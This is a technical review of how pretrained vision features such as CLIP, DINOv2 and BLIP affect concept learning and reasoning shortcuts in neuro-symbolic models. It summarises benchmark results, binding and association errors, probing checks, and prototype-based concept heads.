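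Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared perception trained through rules with large pretrained models that received only a prompt. The best trained system was 31 percentage points more accurate at identifying leaves, but the best prompted one was 15 points more accurate on Clevr. Among the problems that only the trained system solved, it had identified the right concepts in just 16% of cases for leaves and 14% for Clevr. These percentages probably exaggerate how often the trained system was right for the wrong reasons, because they leave out every problem that the prompted model also solved. Still, they show that higher label accuracy after training on labels need not come from better concepts.

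## What pretrained features changed in experiments

Pretrained features have sometimes made label predictions much more accurate without improving concept predictions. On Kand-Logic, for example, CLIP features raised label F1 from 0.72 to 0.99, while concept F1 stayed at about chance level. Concept predictions improved most when the network also learned from concept labels. Many of the comparisons change the architecture, the input or the training along with the backbone, so we can rarely tell what the features alone contributed.

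### CLIP features without rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested CLIP on three rsbench tasks in 2024. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, passed it through CLIP's frozen image encoder and saved the feature vectors. They then trained a small network with two hidden layers to predict the label from those features.

This model has no logical layer and no concept outputs. It received no rules and no concept labels, so it had to learn the whole step from features to labels from the training examples. The researchers compared it with a plain convolutional network that they trained from scratch on the same tasks. The results are averages over ten runs:

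| Task | Label F1, plain network | Label F1, CLIP | Concept F1, plain network | Concept F1, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SDD-OIA | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Only the gain in label prediction on Kand-Logic is large. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the plain network's label F1 had a standard deviation of 0.38 between runs, so a difference of 0.05 means little. The small loss on SDD-OIA is also well within the variation between runs.

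CLIP had another clear advantage on SDD-OIA, in the ambulance scenario with changed rules. Its label F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.81, while the plain network's fell from 0.93 to 0.47. CLIP also did better than DeepProbLog (0.62) and Logic Tensor Networks (0.72).

A developer can replace the old rules in DeepProbLog with the new ones, but the two purely neural models contain no rules to replace and learned from labels that followed the old rules. Their scores therefore probably reflect how well they handle the new test scenes and how often the old and new rules agree. CLIP's features seem to make the label predictions more robust, but the test doesn't show that the model can apply new rules to the concepts it has learned.

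### Reading out the concepts

Because the two neural models have no concept outputs, the researchers had to look for concepts inside them. They used TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier on the network's internal features, usually those of the second-to-last layer, to distinguish images that show the concept from images that don't. The weights of this classifier form a vector v, which points in the direction of the concept. For a new image x, the method then computes

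∇f(h(x)) · v.

Here h(x) is the internal features of the image, f is the network's output as a function of those features, and ∇f is how the output changes with them. A positive score means that moving the features slightly towards the concept would raise the output, so rsbench counts the concept as present.

The score measures whether the prediction responds to a concept, which isn't quite the same as whether the image shows it. An image without a pedestrian can get a positive score for "pedestrian" if adding one would make the network more confident in "stop". A network may also represent a concept in a way that no single direction captures. Bortolotti and colleagues warn that TCAV can therefore underestimate the quality of concepts, even when its linear classifiers do well on new images. They also think it can distort the collapse score in either direction.

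This could matter a lot on Kand-Logic, where both models had a concept F1 of almost exactly 0.33, about what random guessing would give with three colours and three shapes. Yet CLIP got nearly all the labels right, which would be very unlikely if its features contained nothing about colours or shapes.

The rule may explain this. The label depends only on how many different colours and how many different shapes the figures have in each of an example's three images. Each image therefore falls into one of 3 × 3 = 9 cases, although its three figures, with nine possible appearances each, can combine in 729 ways. A network can get every label right by recognising the nine cases, without identifying each figure's colour and shape.

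Even if the network represented red, TCAV might miss it. Making a figure redder completes a pattern in some examples and breaks one in others, whether or not the figure was already red, so the sign of the score is a poor indicator of the figure's actual colour. The concept F1 of 0.32 is therefore weak evidence about what CLIP's features contain. It shows only that better labels did not come with concepts that TCAV could detect.

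### What this leaves open for models with rules

A neuro-symbolic predictor can't skip the individual figures in this way. Its logical layer computes the label from each figure's colour and shape, so the network has to output both. CLIP's features might make these outputs more consistent than features trained from scratch, because a red square and a blue one probably start out further apart.

They couldn't determine the names, however. The rule treats all three colours alike, all three shapes alike, and colour the same way as shape. At least 3! × 3! × 2 = 72 ways of naming the colours and shapes therefore leave every label unchanged, and only one is the intended grounding.

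On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog had a concept F1 score of 0.25 and Logic Tensor Networks had 0.35. Both used small networks trained from scratch and received each figure as a separate cut-out, while CLIP and the plain network received whole images. A fairer test of the features would put a frozen CLIP encoder into DeepProbLog and give it the same cut-outs. Researchers could then compare the concept outputs directly, without TCAV.

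### Pretrained networks under traffic rules

On SDD-OIA, the two neuro-symbolic models in rsbench had a pretrained backbone, a ResNet-18 convolutional network with ImageNet weights that the researchers trained further on the driving labels. DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of 0.80 and a concept F1 of 0.49, and Logic Tensor Networks reached 0.82 and 0.46. Their collapse scores were 0.86 and 0.81, so even with pretraining they used only a small share of the concept combinations.

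A concept bottleneck model with the same type of backbone was also trained on labels for nine of the 21 concepts, using about 700 examples. Its concept F1 of 0.61 was the highest of the five models, but its label F1 was only 0.60. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low label F1 to a linear label layer that is too simple for the traffic rules.

The experiments on real street scenes allow a cleaner comparison, because the features stay the same while the training changes. For BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, an object detector pretrained on everyday photographs from the MS-COCO collection and fine-tuned on the driving images of BDD-100k. A convolutional layer from CBM-AUC, an earlier concept-based model for the same task, turned its output into 2,048 features per image. DeepProbLog received these fixed features and trained only the layers after them:

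| Training | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 0.714 | 0.394 |
| Action labels and an entropy term | 0.721 | 0.481 |
| Action labels and concept labels | 0.682 | 0.605 |
| All three | 0.683 | 0.617 |
| Concept labels alone, with the rules applied afterwards | 0.648 | 0.603 |

With concept labels for the whole training set, the same features supported a concept F1 of about 0.60, which is 0.21 higher than with action labels. A weak backbone can't explain this gap, since the features contained much more information about the concepts than training on action labels extracted.

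The variation between runs supports this. With action labels alone, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.001 for label F1 and 0.062 for concept F1. Networks with nearly the same label F1 learned noticeably different concepts from the same features.

The entropy term raised concept F1 by 0.09 without any concept labels and made results much more similar across runs. But the confusion matrices show that, for some actions, the model still predicted a single combination of concepts for many different true combinations.

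Concept labels lowered label F1 by about 0.03. We would expect this if the features can't separate every concept reliably. In the earlier example with overlapping 2s and 4s, merging the two digits gave a lower label loss than trying to tell them apart.

It is less clear why concept F1 stopped at about 0.62. The features may be part of the reason, but the annotations are also faulty. In many images where the car may turn left, the concepts that would permit the turn are labeled negative, so even the model trained with concept labels learned never to predict them. CBM-AUC, which also learns from concept labels, reached almost the same concept F1 (0.621).

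Concept labels may have partly shaped the features, because one layer came from CBM-AUC. If so, label-only training did poorly even with some help. The trainable part has five layers with about 2.8 million weights, compared with about 43,000 for a single linear layer from 2,048 features to 21 concepts, so it hardly had the advantage of a head that can represent only a few groundings. Without any such restriction, the number of suitable groundings has more than 900 digits, according to the count by Marconato and colleagues.

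### Pretraining on the task itself

A backbone can give a neuro-symbolic model better initial weights without being pretrained on outside images. In *Simple and Effective Transfer Learning for Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2024) first train an ordinary neural network on the task's labels, without any rules. They then copy the weights of its perception part into a neuro-symbolic model and train that model on the same task, without using concept labels at any step.

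Daniele and colleagues reason that only the symbolic part of a task keeps an ordinary network from generalising. For example, the network may not learn addition well enough to handle new cases, but it can still learn to distinguish the digits. The logical layer supplies what the network lacks. They report consistent improvements across several neuro-symbolic methods and datasets.

Whether this also helps against reasoning shortcuts should depend on the labels. If the label is the sum of two digits and training covers all pairs, a network that gives 3s and 5s the same features will get some sums wrong. The first stage therefore has to separate all ten digits, and the second stage starts from useful features. If the label is the parity of the sum, the first stage can reach perfect accuracy with one set of features for odd digits and another for even ones. The neuro-symbolic model may then also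 fail to distinguish digits of the same parity, which is the collapse it was supposed to avoid.

The method thus seems best suited to tasks where the labels determine the concepts but training gets stuck, such as the addition task on which DeepProbLog classified every digit as 0.

### A vision-language model with concept labels

*The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* reports much better concepts, but its main system, NeSyGPT, learns them from concept labels. The researchers fine-tuned the vision-language model BLIP on labelled images to answer questions such as "which suit is this?" The loss on the final labels never changed BLIP's weights, so it could not corrupt the concepts.

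*The Role of Foundation Models in Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives concept accuracy separately from task accuracy:

| Images | Labelled images | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 92.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| Playing cards, standard deck | 52 | 98.3% |
| Playing cards, standard deck | 520 | 100% |
| Plant leaves, 38 classes | 380 | 88.3% |
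| Plant leaves, 38 classes | 3,800 | 98.7% |
| Clevr-Hans scenes | 9,000 | 41.0% |
| Clevr scenes | 70,000 | 93.4% |

One labelled picture of each card was enough to recognise 98.3% of new pictures. Scenes with several objects needed far more labels, although they were also scored more strictly. A Clevr-Hans scene counts as correct only if BLIP gets every property of every object right. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 97.8% per property would make only 41% of scenes fully correct when each has ten objects with four properties per object.

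The Clevr-Hans results also show that label accuracy can far exceed concept accuracy without a reasoning shortcut. After fine-tuning on 9,000 scenes, the system classified 86.3% of scenes correctly but described fewer than half as many completely correctly. The class depends on only some of the objects, so mistakes about the others don't affect the classification.

Several systems in the comparison are closer to using pretrained features without concept labels. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, had the correct rules, and trained on task labels alone. The researchers also tried BLIP this way, with a method that guesses concept labels consistent with the rules and trains on them. On the playing cards and the plant leaves, training reached the 24-hour time limit, so these tests provide little evidence about the concepts BLIP would eventually have learned.

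One of the ImageNet systems, Embed2Sym, first groups the images by their features and then has a solver choose a name for each group that fits the task labels. On the plant leaves, the pretrained transformer produced fairly good groups without fine-tuning. Naming the groups was harder because many choices of names fitted the labels. Adding more labelled examples hardly changed the results.

Some of these names can't be recovered from the task's labels. Each input is a collection of fields containing several leaves each, and the label indicates whether some set of at most two diseases includes at least one from every field. "Healthy" doesn't count as a disease. The label depends on which leaves are healthy and which share a disease, but not on the diseases' names, so swapping two disease names throughout leaves every label unchanged.

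The card game has the same problem with its suits. The highest card in the first player's suit wins, so swapping all hearts and spades doesn't change the winner. NeSyGPT avoids this because BLIP's examples are labelled by suit.

### How the pretraining fits the task

The survey by Marconato and colleagues mentions a simple game in which an agent moves around a grid and collects shapes with different rewards. One system based on Logic Tensor Networks used pretrained shape detectors and classified each of the 25 cells separately, and no reasoning shortcuts appeared. The pretraining suited the task almost perfectly because the detectors had already learned the concept that the rules use. Dividing the image into cells must also have helped.

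The other tasks fit their backbones less closely:

| Task | Backbone | Effect on labels | Effect on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | CLIP, frozen, no rules | No clear change | No gain found by TCAV |
| Kand-Logic | CLIP, frozen, no rules | Large gain | No gain found by TCAV |
| SDD-OIA | CLIP, frozen, no rules | Gain only under changed rules | No gain found by TCAV |
| SDD-OIA | ImageNet network, fine-tuned, with rules | No comparison without pretraining | Low quality with action labels alone |
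| BDD-OIA | Driving-scene detector, frozen, with rules | No comparison without pretraining | Low quality with action labels alone, much better with concept labels |
| Digits and playing cards | BLIP, fine-tuned on concept labels | Better than an ImageNet network | Fewer concept labels needed than for an ImageNet network |
| Plant leaves | BLIP, fine-tuned on concept labels | About the same as an ImageNet network | 88.3% correct with 380 labels |

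CLIP's effect on labels roughly matches what it learned in pretraining. Captions often mention colours and simple shapes, which are all that Kand-Logic contains. CLIP brought no clear gain on handwritten digits, which were enlarged from 28 to 224 pixels per side and look much less like captioned web images.

The comparison between BLIP and the ImageNet transformer supports the same conclusion. Both networks learned from concept labels in the last two rows of the table. BLIP did better on digits and playing cards, which have little in common with typical ImageNet photographs, but the two did about equally well on plant leaves, which are more similar to those photographs. BLIP also has a different architecture and learned from far more images, so the similarity between pretraining and task images is only part of the explanation.

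The training objective also has to fit the concepts. BDD-100k images are very similar to those in BDD-OIA, but a detector learns to find and classify objects. Several of the 21 driving concepts, such as a clear road or a solid line on the left, aren't objects. Others depend on a property of an object, such as a traffic light's colour, that a detector may not need for recognising the object. This may be one reason concept F1 stayed near 0.6 even with full concept labels.

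A close match makes the right concepts easier to learn, but whether a system learns them from task labels still depends on the rules. The systems with the ImageNet transformer show this on two tasks that use pairs of digits. In one, the label is the sum of the digits. In the other, called E9P, the label is the second digit if the first is even, and the second digit plus 9 if the first is odd. Any E9P label except 9 determines the second digit, while a sum of 9 can come from ten pairs. With the same backbone and images, all but one of the systems trained on task labels were more accurate on E9P than on the sum task.

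## Concept confusions that pretrained features bring with them

Pretrained features can confuse concepts before the rules have any influence. For example, if a picture shows a lemon next to an aubergine, CLIP tends to label the lemon purple. Whether a neuro-symbolic model inherits such an error depends on which part of CLIP causes it.

In most well-known tests, CLIP compares an image with several captions and picks the caption whose vector is most similar to the image's. A wrong choice can come from the image features, the text features or the match between them. A concept head trained on image features uses no captions, so it avoids errors that arise only in matching. A head initialized with CLIP's text vectors for "red light" and "pedestrian" has the matching errors from the start too.

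### Attributes attached to the wrong object

A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. To tell them apart, a model must represent which colour belongs to which shape, an ability called binding.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tests CLIP on images of two objects, each paired with the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption 56% of the time on Clevr and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of rendered animals, compared with 50% for guessing.

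They then ignored the captions and trained a linear classifier for each kind of object to predict that object's attribute from the frozen image features. Accuracy was 96% on Clevr and 99% and 95% on the animals. The image features therefore encode which attribute belongs to which object, and the failure is mostly in matching images to captions. A single linear transformation of the text vectors raised correct caption choices on the Clevr test scenes from 58% to 95%.

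*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) explains why the classifiers succeed. In both CLIP and DINOv2, the vector for a two-object scene is roughly the sum of two object vectors. Each object vector contains more than separate parts for colour and shape. Subtracting the colour and shape parts from CLIP's image vectors lowered a classifier's accuracy at recognising the objects only from 96% to 85%, while subtracting the whole object vectors lowered it to 1%.

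However, the extra part doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict a scene's vector from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes containing only objects absent from training. The predicted vectors usually indicated the right colours and shapes, but they identified the right objects in at most 20% of cases for either image encoder. A concept head that reads blue cubes and red spheres correctly may therefore misread a red cube if its training images contained none.

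Crowded scenes are also harder. In the CLEVR test by Koishigarina and colleagues, accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

### One vector for the image or one for each patch

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each, usually along with one summary vector for the whole image. Binding depends heavily on which of these vectors the concept head receives.

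Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much the features Z reveal about O, the list of objects present in a scene:

β = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O).

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the features, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. A β of 1 means that the features determine exactly which objects are there. Each test image contained 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The results for DINOv2-Large are:

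| Features | Classifier | β |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector | Linear | 14.3% |
| Summary vector | Four-layer network | 48.5% |
| All patch vectors | Attention over patches, then a quadratic layer | 92.2% |

Most of what the linear classifier recovered was which colours and shapes were present. It recovered only 0.8% of the remaining information about the objects. The 95% to 99% for CLIP is not directly comparable, because those scenes had only two objects. On another set of coloured shapes, CLIP did somewhat better than DINOv2, and better still with larger input images.

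The main evidence that self-supervised models learn binding comes from their patch vectors. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. Always answering "no" would be right 72.6% of the time. Accuracy was 90.2% with DINOv2-Large, 82.9% with CLIP and 76.3% with MAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images. None of these models was trained on object outlines.

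Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the test with the newer DINOv3 and found clear limits. On the largest objects, the classifier gave two patches of the same object an average 0.74 probability of belonging together when they were at most three patches apart, but only 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. It was also 12.5 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. Street scenes often contain such same-class pairs, such as two traffic lights showing different colours for different lanes.

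Giving the head a separate cut-out of each object avoids most of these errors, unless the cut-outs overlap.

### A property inferred from its usual companion

The purple lemon comes from Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, who call this error concept association bias. They placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. CLIP chose the right colour in 1.1% of cases and the other object's colour in 93.2%. When the picture showed only one object, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time.

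Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP picks the caption that covers more of the image. In a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, "lemon" already implies yellow, so the word "yellow" adds little, while "purple" accounts for the aubergine. The wrong colour no longer had this advantage when the objects had unnatural colours, such as a red lemon and a green aubergine. CLIP then chose the right colour in 43.6% of cases and the other object's colour in 51.7%.

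This explanation concerns captions, so a head trained on image features should escape this form of the bias, but it can acquire a related one. Yamada and colleagues trained an extra transformer layer on top of frozen CLIP encoders to answer questions about photographs. Accuracy rose to 35.2% on naturally coloured pairs but fell to 21.6% on unnaturally coloured pairs, where about 71% of the answers named a colour that neither object had. The layer had apparently learned which colours objects usually have. It also received text features, but a head without them could learn the same association from training images in which lemons are always yellow.

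Unusual colours also make objects harder to recognise. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), they lowered CLIP's accuracy by 30 percentage points when it chose among class names, and its prediction for a yellow aubergine shifted towards "lemon". CLIP also confuses objects with their backgrounds. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that when the object in front was coloured, CLIP named the colour of a grey, black or white background correctly in only 5% of cases, giving the object's colour instead. According to *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), railway tracks make CLIP predict a locomotive or bullet train even when the picture shows a different object.

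These three tests also use text, so they don't show how much of the problem lies in the image features. Two other studies suggest that some of it does. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) attributes the bias to objects and scenes that often occur together in CLIP's training data, and finds that part of it comes from the image encoder. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces how CLIP and DINO image encoders recognise abstract concepts in icons. Internal features for concrete things such as fire contributed to recognising "angry", and interventions on such features confirmed their role.

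An icon of an angry face may well contain flames, so this shortcut is often useful. It could be dangerous for a driving concept, because a "pedestrian" output that relies on zebra crossings will miss a person who steps out between parked cars.

### Nearly identical features, counting, and left and right

If two images have almost the same feature vector, a linear head has difficulty giving them different concepts. We can calculate how much difficulty. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the head should give a binary concept a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other. The log-odds then have to differ by 2 log 9 ≈ 4.39. Two vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so the head's weight vector must have a length of at least 4.39 divided by that distance:

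| Cosine similarity | Distance | Minimum length of the weight vector | Relative weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 13.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 31.1 | 50 |

The last column assumes the usual penalty on squared weights. Large weights also amplify any irrelevant variation in the same direction. So even if the difference between the images is present, a head trained on few examples may not find it.

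Reviewing earlier work, Koishigarina and colleagues write that CLIP's image encoder tends to capture the general content of an image and miss finer details that distinguish objects. They attribute CLIP's difficulties with numbers and spatial relations to the text encoder. A trained head doesn't use the text encoder, but the image features may still be unreliable for numbers and spatial relations.

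Counting could fail because of how CLIP combines objects. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's vector for a two-object scene lies close to the line between the vectors for each object alone. If this held exactly, two identical red cones would produce the same vector as one. Real vectors probably contain some information about the number of objects, but a rule that depends on counting is safer with a detector that finds each object first.

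The evidence on position is mixed. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested DINOv3 on simple drawings of faces. With one face in the image, a linear readout recovered all nine geometric properties with correlations of at least 0.98. With two faces, it explained less than about 45% of the variation in any property. A linear head can therefore read the geometry of a single object accurately from these features, but it may not be able to tell which of two objects is on the left. Pretraining with random horizontal flips would make this even harder.

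### Artefacts

An artefact is something in an image that is unrelated to a concept but happens to appear with it, such as a watermark or a ruler. Artefacts put the trained head at a disadvantage compared with text matching.

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) broke down CLIP's image features into 30,000 components and measured how much each one contributed to a prediction. It found hundreds of surprising components, some of which responded to written words or to dataset artefacts. Ambiguous words caused problems for text matching, but it was more robust to accidental correlations than linear classifiers trained on the image features. In a test on skin lesions, such a classifier relied on background features, and correcting this made it more robust.

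The difference is plausible. Captions from across the web determine CLIP's text vector for "melanoma", so a quirk of one hospital's photographs cannot change it. A linear classifier uses whatever separates the training images. If the backbone encodes a ruler more clearly than the edge of a lesion, the ruler is easier to learn. A neuro-symbolic model has even less protection. Its head doesn't receive the concept labels that a linear classifier learns from, so any artefact that helps predict the final label can become part of a concept.

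### What the rules can correct

The label loss can correct a confusion only if the confusion changes a label. The next few paragraphs again use the rule that a car must stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. All the probabilities in them are invented.

Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the backbone's features lead the head to output 0.7 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76, which gives a label loss of 0.27. Gradient descent lowers this loss by raising the log-odds of both concepts, each in proportion to its current probability, so the log-odds of "red light" rise 3.5 times as much as those of "pedestrian".

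The label loss thus reinforces the error. If the head trained only on this image and could adjust the two outputs freely, "pedestrian" would reach only 0.47 by the time "red light" reached 0.99. The probability of "stop" would then be 0.995, so the label loss would be close to zero. If the same outputs were used for an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians, the probability of driving on would be 0.53. If the features had favoured "pedestrian" at the start, the same loss would have strengthened the correct concept.

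Suppose the image shows a green light and no pedestrian, and the head again outputs 0.7 and 0.2. The car may go, but the model gives this a probability of only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The loss is 1.43, and its gradient pushes the "red light" output down about three times as strongly as the first image pushed it up. Confusing red with green changes the label, so training discourages it.

Even then, the head can separate two concepts only if the features differ between them. Suppose 18% of training images show a red light, another 2% show a red car beside a green light, and a frozen backbone gives both kinds of image the same features. If none of these images contain pedestrians, the head minimizes its loss by outputting 0.9 for "red light" on all of them. This adds 0.065 to the average label loss, which further training of the head can't remove, though fine-tuning the backbone might.

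Whether training can correct binding errors depends on the task's rule. In Kand-Logic, exchanging the colours of two figures in one image changes neither the number of different colours nor the number of different shapes, so the label loss never penalises the exchange. In CLE4EVR, the rsbench variant of Clevr, a scene is positive by default if it contains two objects with the same colour and shape. Exchanging the colours of a red cube and a blue sphere leaves a two-object scene negative, but if the scene also contains a second red cube, the exchange breaks up the matching pair and the predicted label becomes wrong. Training on CLE4EVR can therefore correct binding errors if it includes enough scenes with such pairs.

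### Checks before training

Before training the model through the rules, developers can look for these confusions, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict one concept from frozen features. The probe needs a small sample of images with known concepts. Developers should label these images by hand, or at least check any labels from a vision-language model, because such models sometimes give one object the attribute of a neighbour of the same class. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines this error.

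There is some evidence that such probes predict later success. Dong and colleagues used linear layers to predict the state of simulated scenes from nine pretrained backbones. Backbones that gave more accurate predictions also tended to give better robot control, and this accuracy was more strongly related to control than the other measures they compared.

A probe should have the same form as the planned concept head and receive the same features. Otherwise the result can be misleading, as the gap between 14.3% and 92.2% for DINOv2 shows. The sample also needs enough examples of each concept. If a probe gets 90 of 100 pedestrians right, the standard error is three percentage points, but at the same accuracy on only ten pedestrians it would be more than nine.

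The score needs a sensible baseline too. Koishigarina and colleagues trained an image encoder to record which attributes were present without linking them to objects. A probe on its features still named the right attribute 66% of the time, far above the 12% from guessing among eight colours. But with two objects, picking one of the two colours present is right half the time, so 50% is a more sensible baseline. A backbone with random weights is another useful comparison. In the drawings of faces, random weights did as well as pretrained DINOv3 on face position, size and skin colour, so high scores on these properties are not evidence that pretraining helps.

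Next, developers should test the probes on unusual combinations, because a probe can score well on ordinary images by detecting objects that usually appear with the concept. For "pedestrian", they could compare people on zebra crossings with people elsewhere, and add some empty crossings. For "red light", they could include red cars beside green lights. If real examples are too rare, a renderer such as the one behind SDD-OIA can generate them.

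A stricter version leaves some concept combinations out of the probe's training data. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) does this with one linear probe per concept on several backbones, including SigLIP 2 and DINOv3. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that two combinations per concept value are enough to generalise to all the others, provided the features are a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. It also finds that many plausible combinations are rare or missing even in LAION-400M's 400 million images, so developers can't assume that large backbones meet this condition.

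Finally, developers can compare the probes' confusion matrix with the rules. For each confusion, they check whether it would change the label of any combination of concepts in the training data. rsbench also includes a program, countrss, that uses automated reasoning to count all the shortcuts a task permits. For the stopping rule, with stop signs added as a third reason to stop, the comparison might look like this (the error rates are invented):

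| Confusion | Probe error | Does it change a label? | Likely result of training on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian read as red light | 12% | No | The error stays or grows |
| Green light read as red light | 8% | Yes | Training works against it, but a frozen backbone may limit the improvement |
| Stop sign read as red light | 1% | No | The features separate the two, but the head can still merge them |
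| Pedestrian read as green light | 1% | Yes | The error is unlikely to last |

The second column should come from images that show only one of the two concepts, because reporting both is correct when a red light and a pedestrian appear together.

The low probe error in the row for stop signs doesn't mean that a head trained only on "stop" will distinguish stop signs from red lights.

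## Attaching names to good features with a few labelled examples

If the images of each digit form a separate cluster in the feature space, labelling one image as a 3 can be enough to identify every 3 in the dataset, because the others are in the same cluster. Without such clusters, a labelled image helps much less, because a flexible network can memorise that one image as a 3 and still classify all the other 3s as 5s.

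Rules can sometimes supply the names instead. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025) describes a network pretrained without labels to have one hidden unit per symbol. The program then picks the assignment of units to symbols that best fits its knowledge base. Topan and colleagues similarly used the rules of Sudoku and the labels of the empty cells. This can't work in the parity task, because all 28,800 one-to-one groundings fit equally well.

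### How many labels a task needs

For the parity task, we can count the groundings that remain after labelling some of the digits. Suppose the model gives all images of a digit the same output, so that one labelled 3 fixes the output for every 3. That label also shows that digits keep their parity. Each unlabelled digit can then go to any of the five outputs with its parity or, if the digits have to stay separate, to any of those not yet taken:

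| Labelled digits | Groundings left if digits may merge | Groundings left if digits stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,531,250 | 28,800 |
| One | 1,953,125 | 2,880 |
| Two odd and two even | 15,625 | 36 |
| Four odd and four even | 25 | 1 |
| All ten | 1 | 1 |

The counts include the intended grounding. Separate clusters reduce the number of labels needed here by two, because the last odd digit and the last even digit can be named by elimination.

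MNIST-EvenOdd needs fewer labels because its sums carry more information. If the model reads 4 correctly, then 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12 determine 6 and 8, and then 0 + 6 = 6 and 2 + 8 = 10 determine 0 and 2. One labelled odd digit determines the other odd digits in the same way, so two labels remove all 35 shortcuts. One label may not be enough because, as Takemura and colleagues explain, the names in two groups of concepts can change independently when no training example connects the groups. If the model also keeps the digits separate, only one shortcut remains, and it renames every digit, so one label is enough to remove it.

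### Prototypes instead of a free concept head

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, replace the usual concept head with prototypes. The prototype of a concept is the average feature vector of its labelled examples:

m_c = (1/n) Σ f(x), with the sum running over the n labelled examples of concept c.

The model classifies a new image by its squared distance to each prototype:

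p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖f(x) − m_k‖²), with the sum running over all concepts k in the same group, such as the ten digits.

Suppose an image has a squared distance of 1 to the prototype for "3", 2 to the prototype for "5" and 6 to the prototype for "8", and is very far from the rest. The model then gives it a probability of 0.73 for "3", 0.27 for "5" and less than 0.01 for "8".

During training, the program recomputes the prototypes from labelled images using the current network. If a concept has further labelled images, the network also learns to classify those. For images without concept labels, the logical layer uses the concept probabilities to compute the label loss as usual. Both losses update the same network, so the prototypes change with the features.

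Multiplying out the squared distance shows that the formula is equivalent to a linear head with weight rows 2m_c and constants −‖m_c‖². Training can adjust the rows of an ordinary linear head freely, and swapping the rows for 3 and 5 doesn't affect the parity labels. Here the rows come from labelled images, so to swap the names, the network would have to place the labelled 3 among the 5s and the labelled 5 among the 3s while leaving the other images where they are. This is difficult for a network that gives similar images similar features.

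Andolfi and Giunchiglia also prove that the label loss moves an image's features according to how close they are to each prototype. The gradient of an ordinary linear head has the same form, with weight rows in place of prototypes, so the advantage of prototypes must come from tying them to labelled images.

### The separability assumption

To count the remaining shortcuts, Andolfi and Giunchiglia assume separability: all images of a concept are closest to the same prototype, and different concepts are closest to different prototypes. The nearest prototype may still have the wrong name. A grounding α is then optimal only if it meets two conditions:

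- α(g) = g for every concept g with a labelled example.
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, where β again stands for the rules.

This gives the same count as labelling every occurrence of those concepts in the training set. With one example of every concept, only the intended grounding remains.

However, the result depends largely on this assumption, which already rules out collapse and mixed concepts. The proof doesn't show that training produces separable features. A contrastive loss or a pretrained backbone could help produce them, but labels would still be needed to name them.

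### Pretraining on the same labels

The benefit could come from the labels alone, regardless of the head's form. To test this, Andolfi and Giunchiglia also used the labelled images to pretrain ordinary backbones before training them through the rules. They labelled one image per digit for MNIST-EvenOdd, one per combination of shape and colour for Kand-Logic, and 126 driving frames for BDD-OIA. For pretraining, they added 223 altered copies of each digit and 163 of each figure, but no altered copies of the driving frames.

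This is pretraining on a handful of labelled task images, so it doesn't tell us how well CLIP or DINO features would do. With DeepProbLog, concept F1 over ten runs was:

| Task | No concept labels | Pretrained backbone | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.55 ± 0.28 | 0.96 ± 0.04 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| BDD-OIA | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.16 ± 0.15 |

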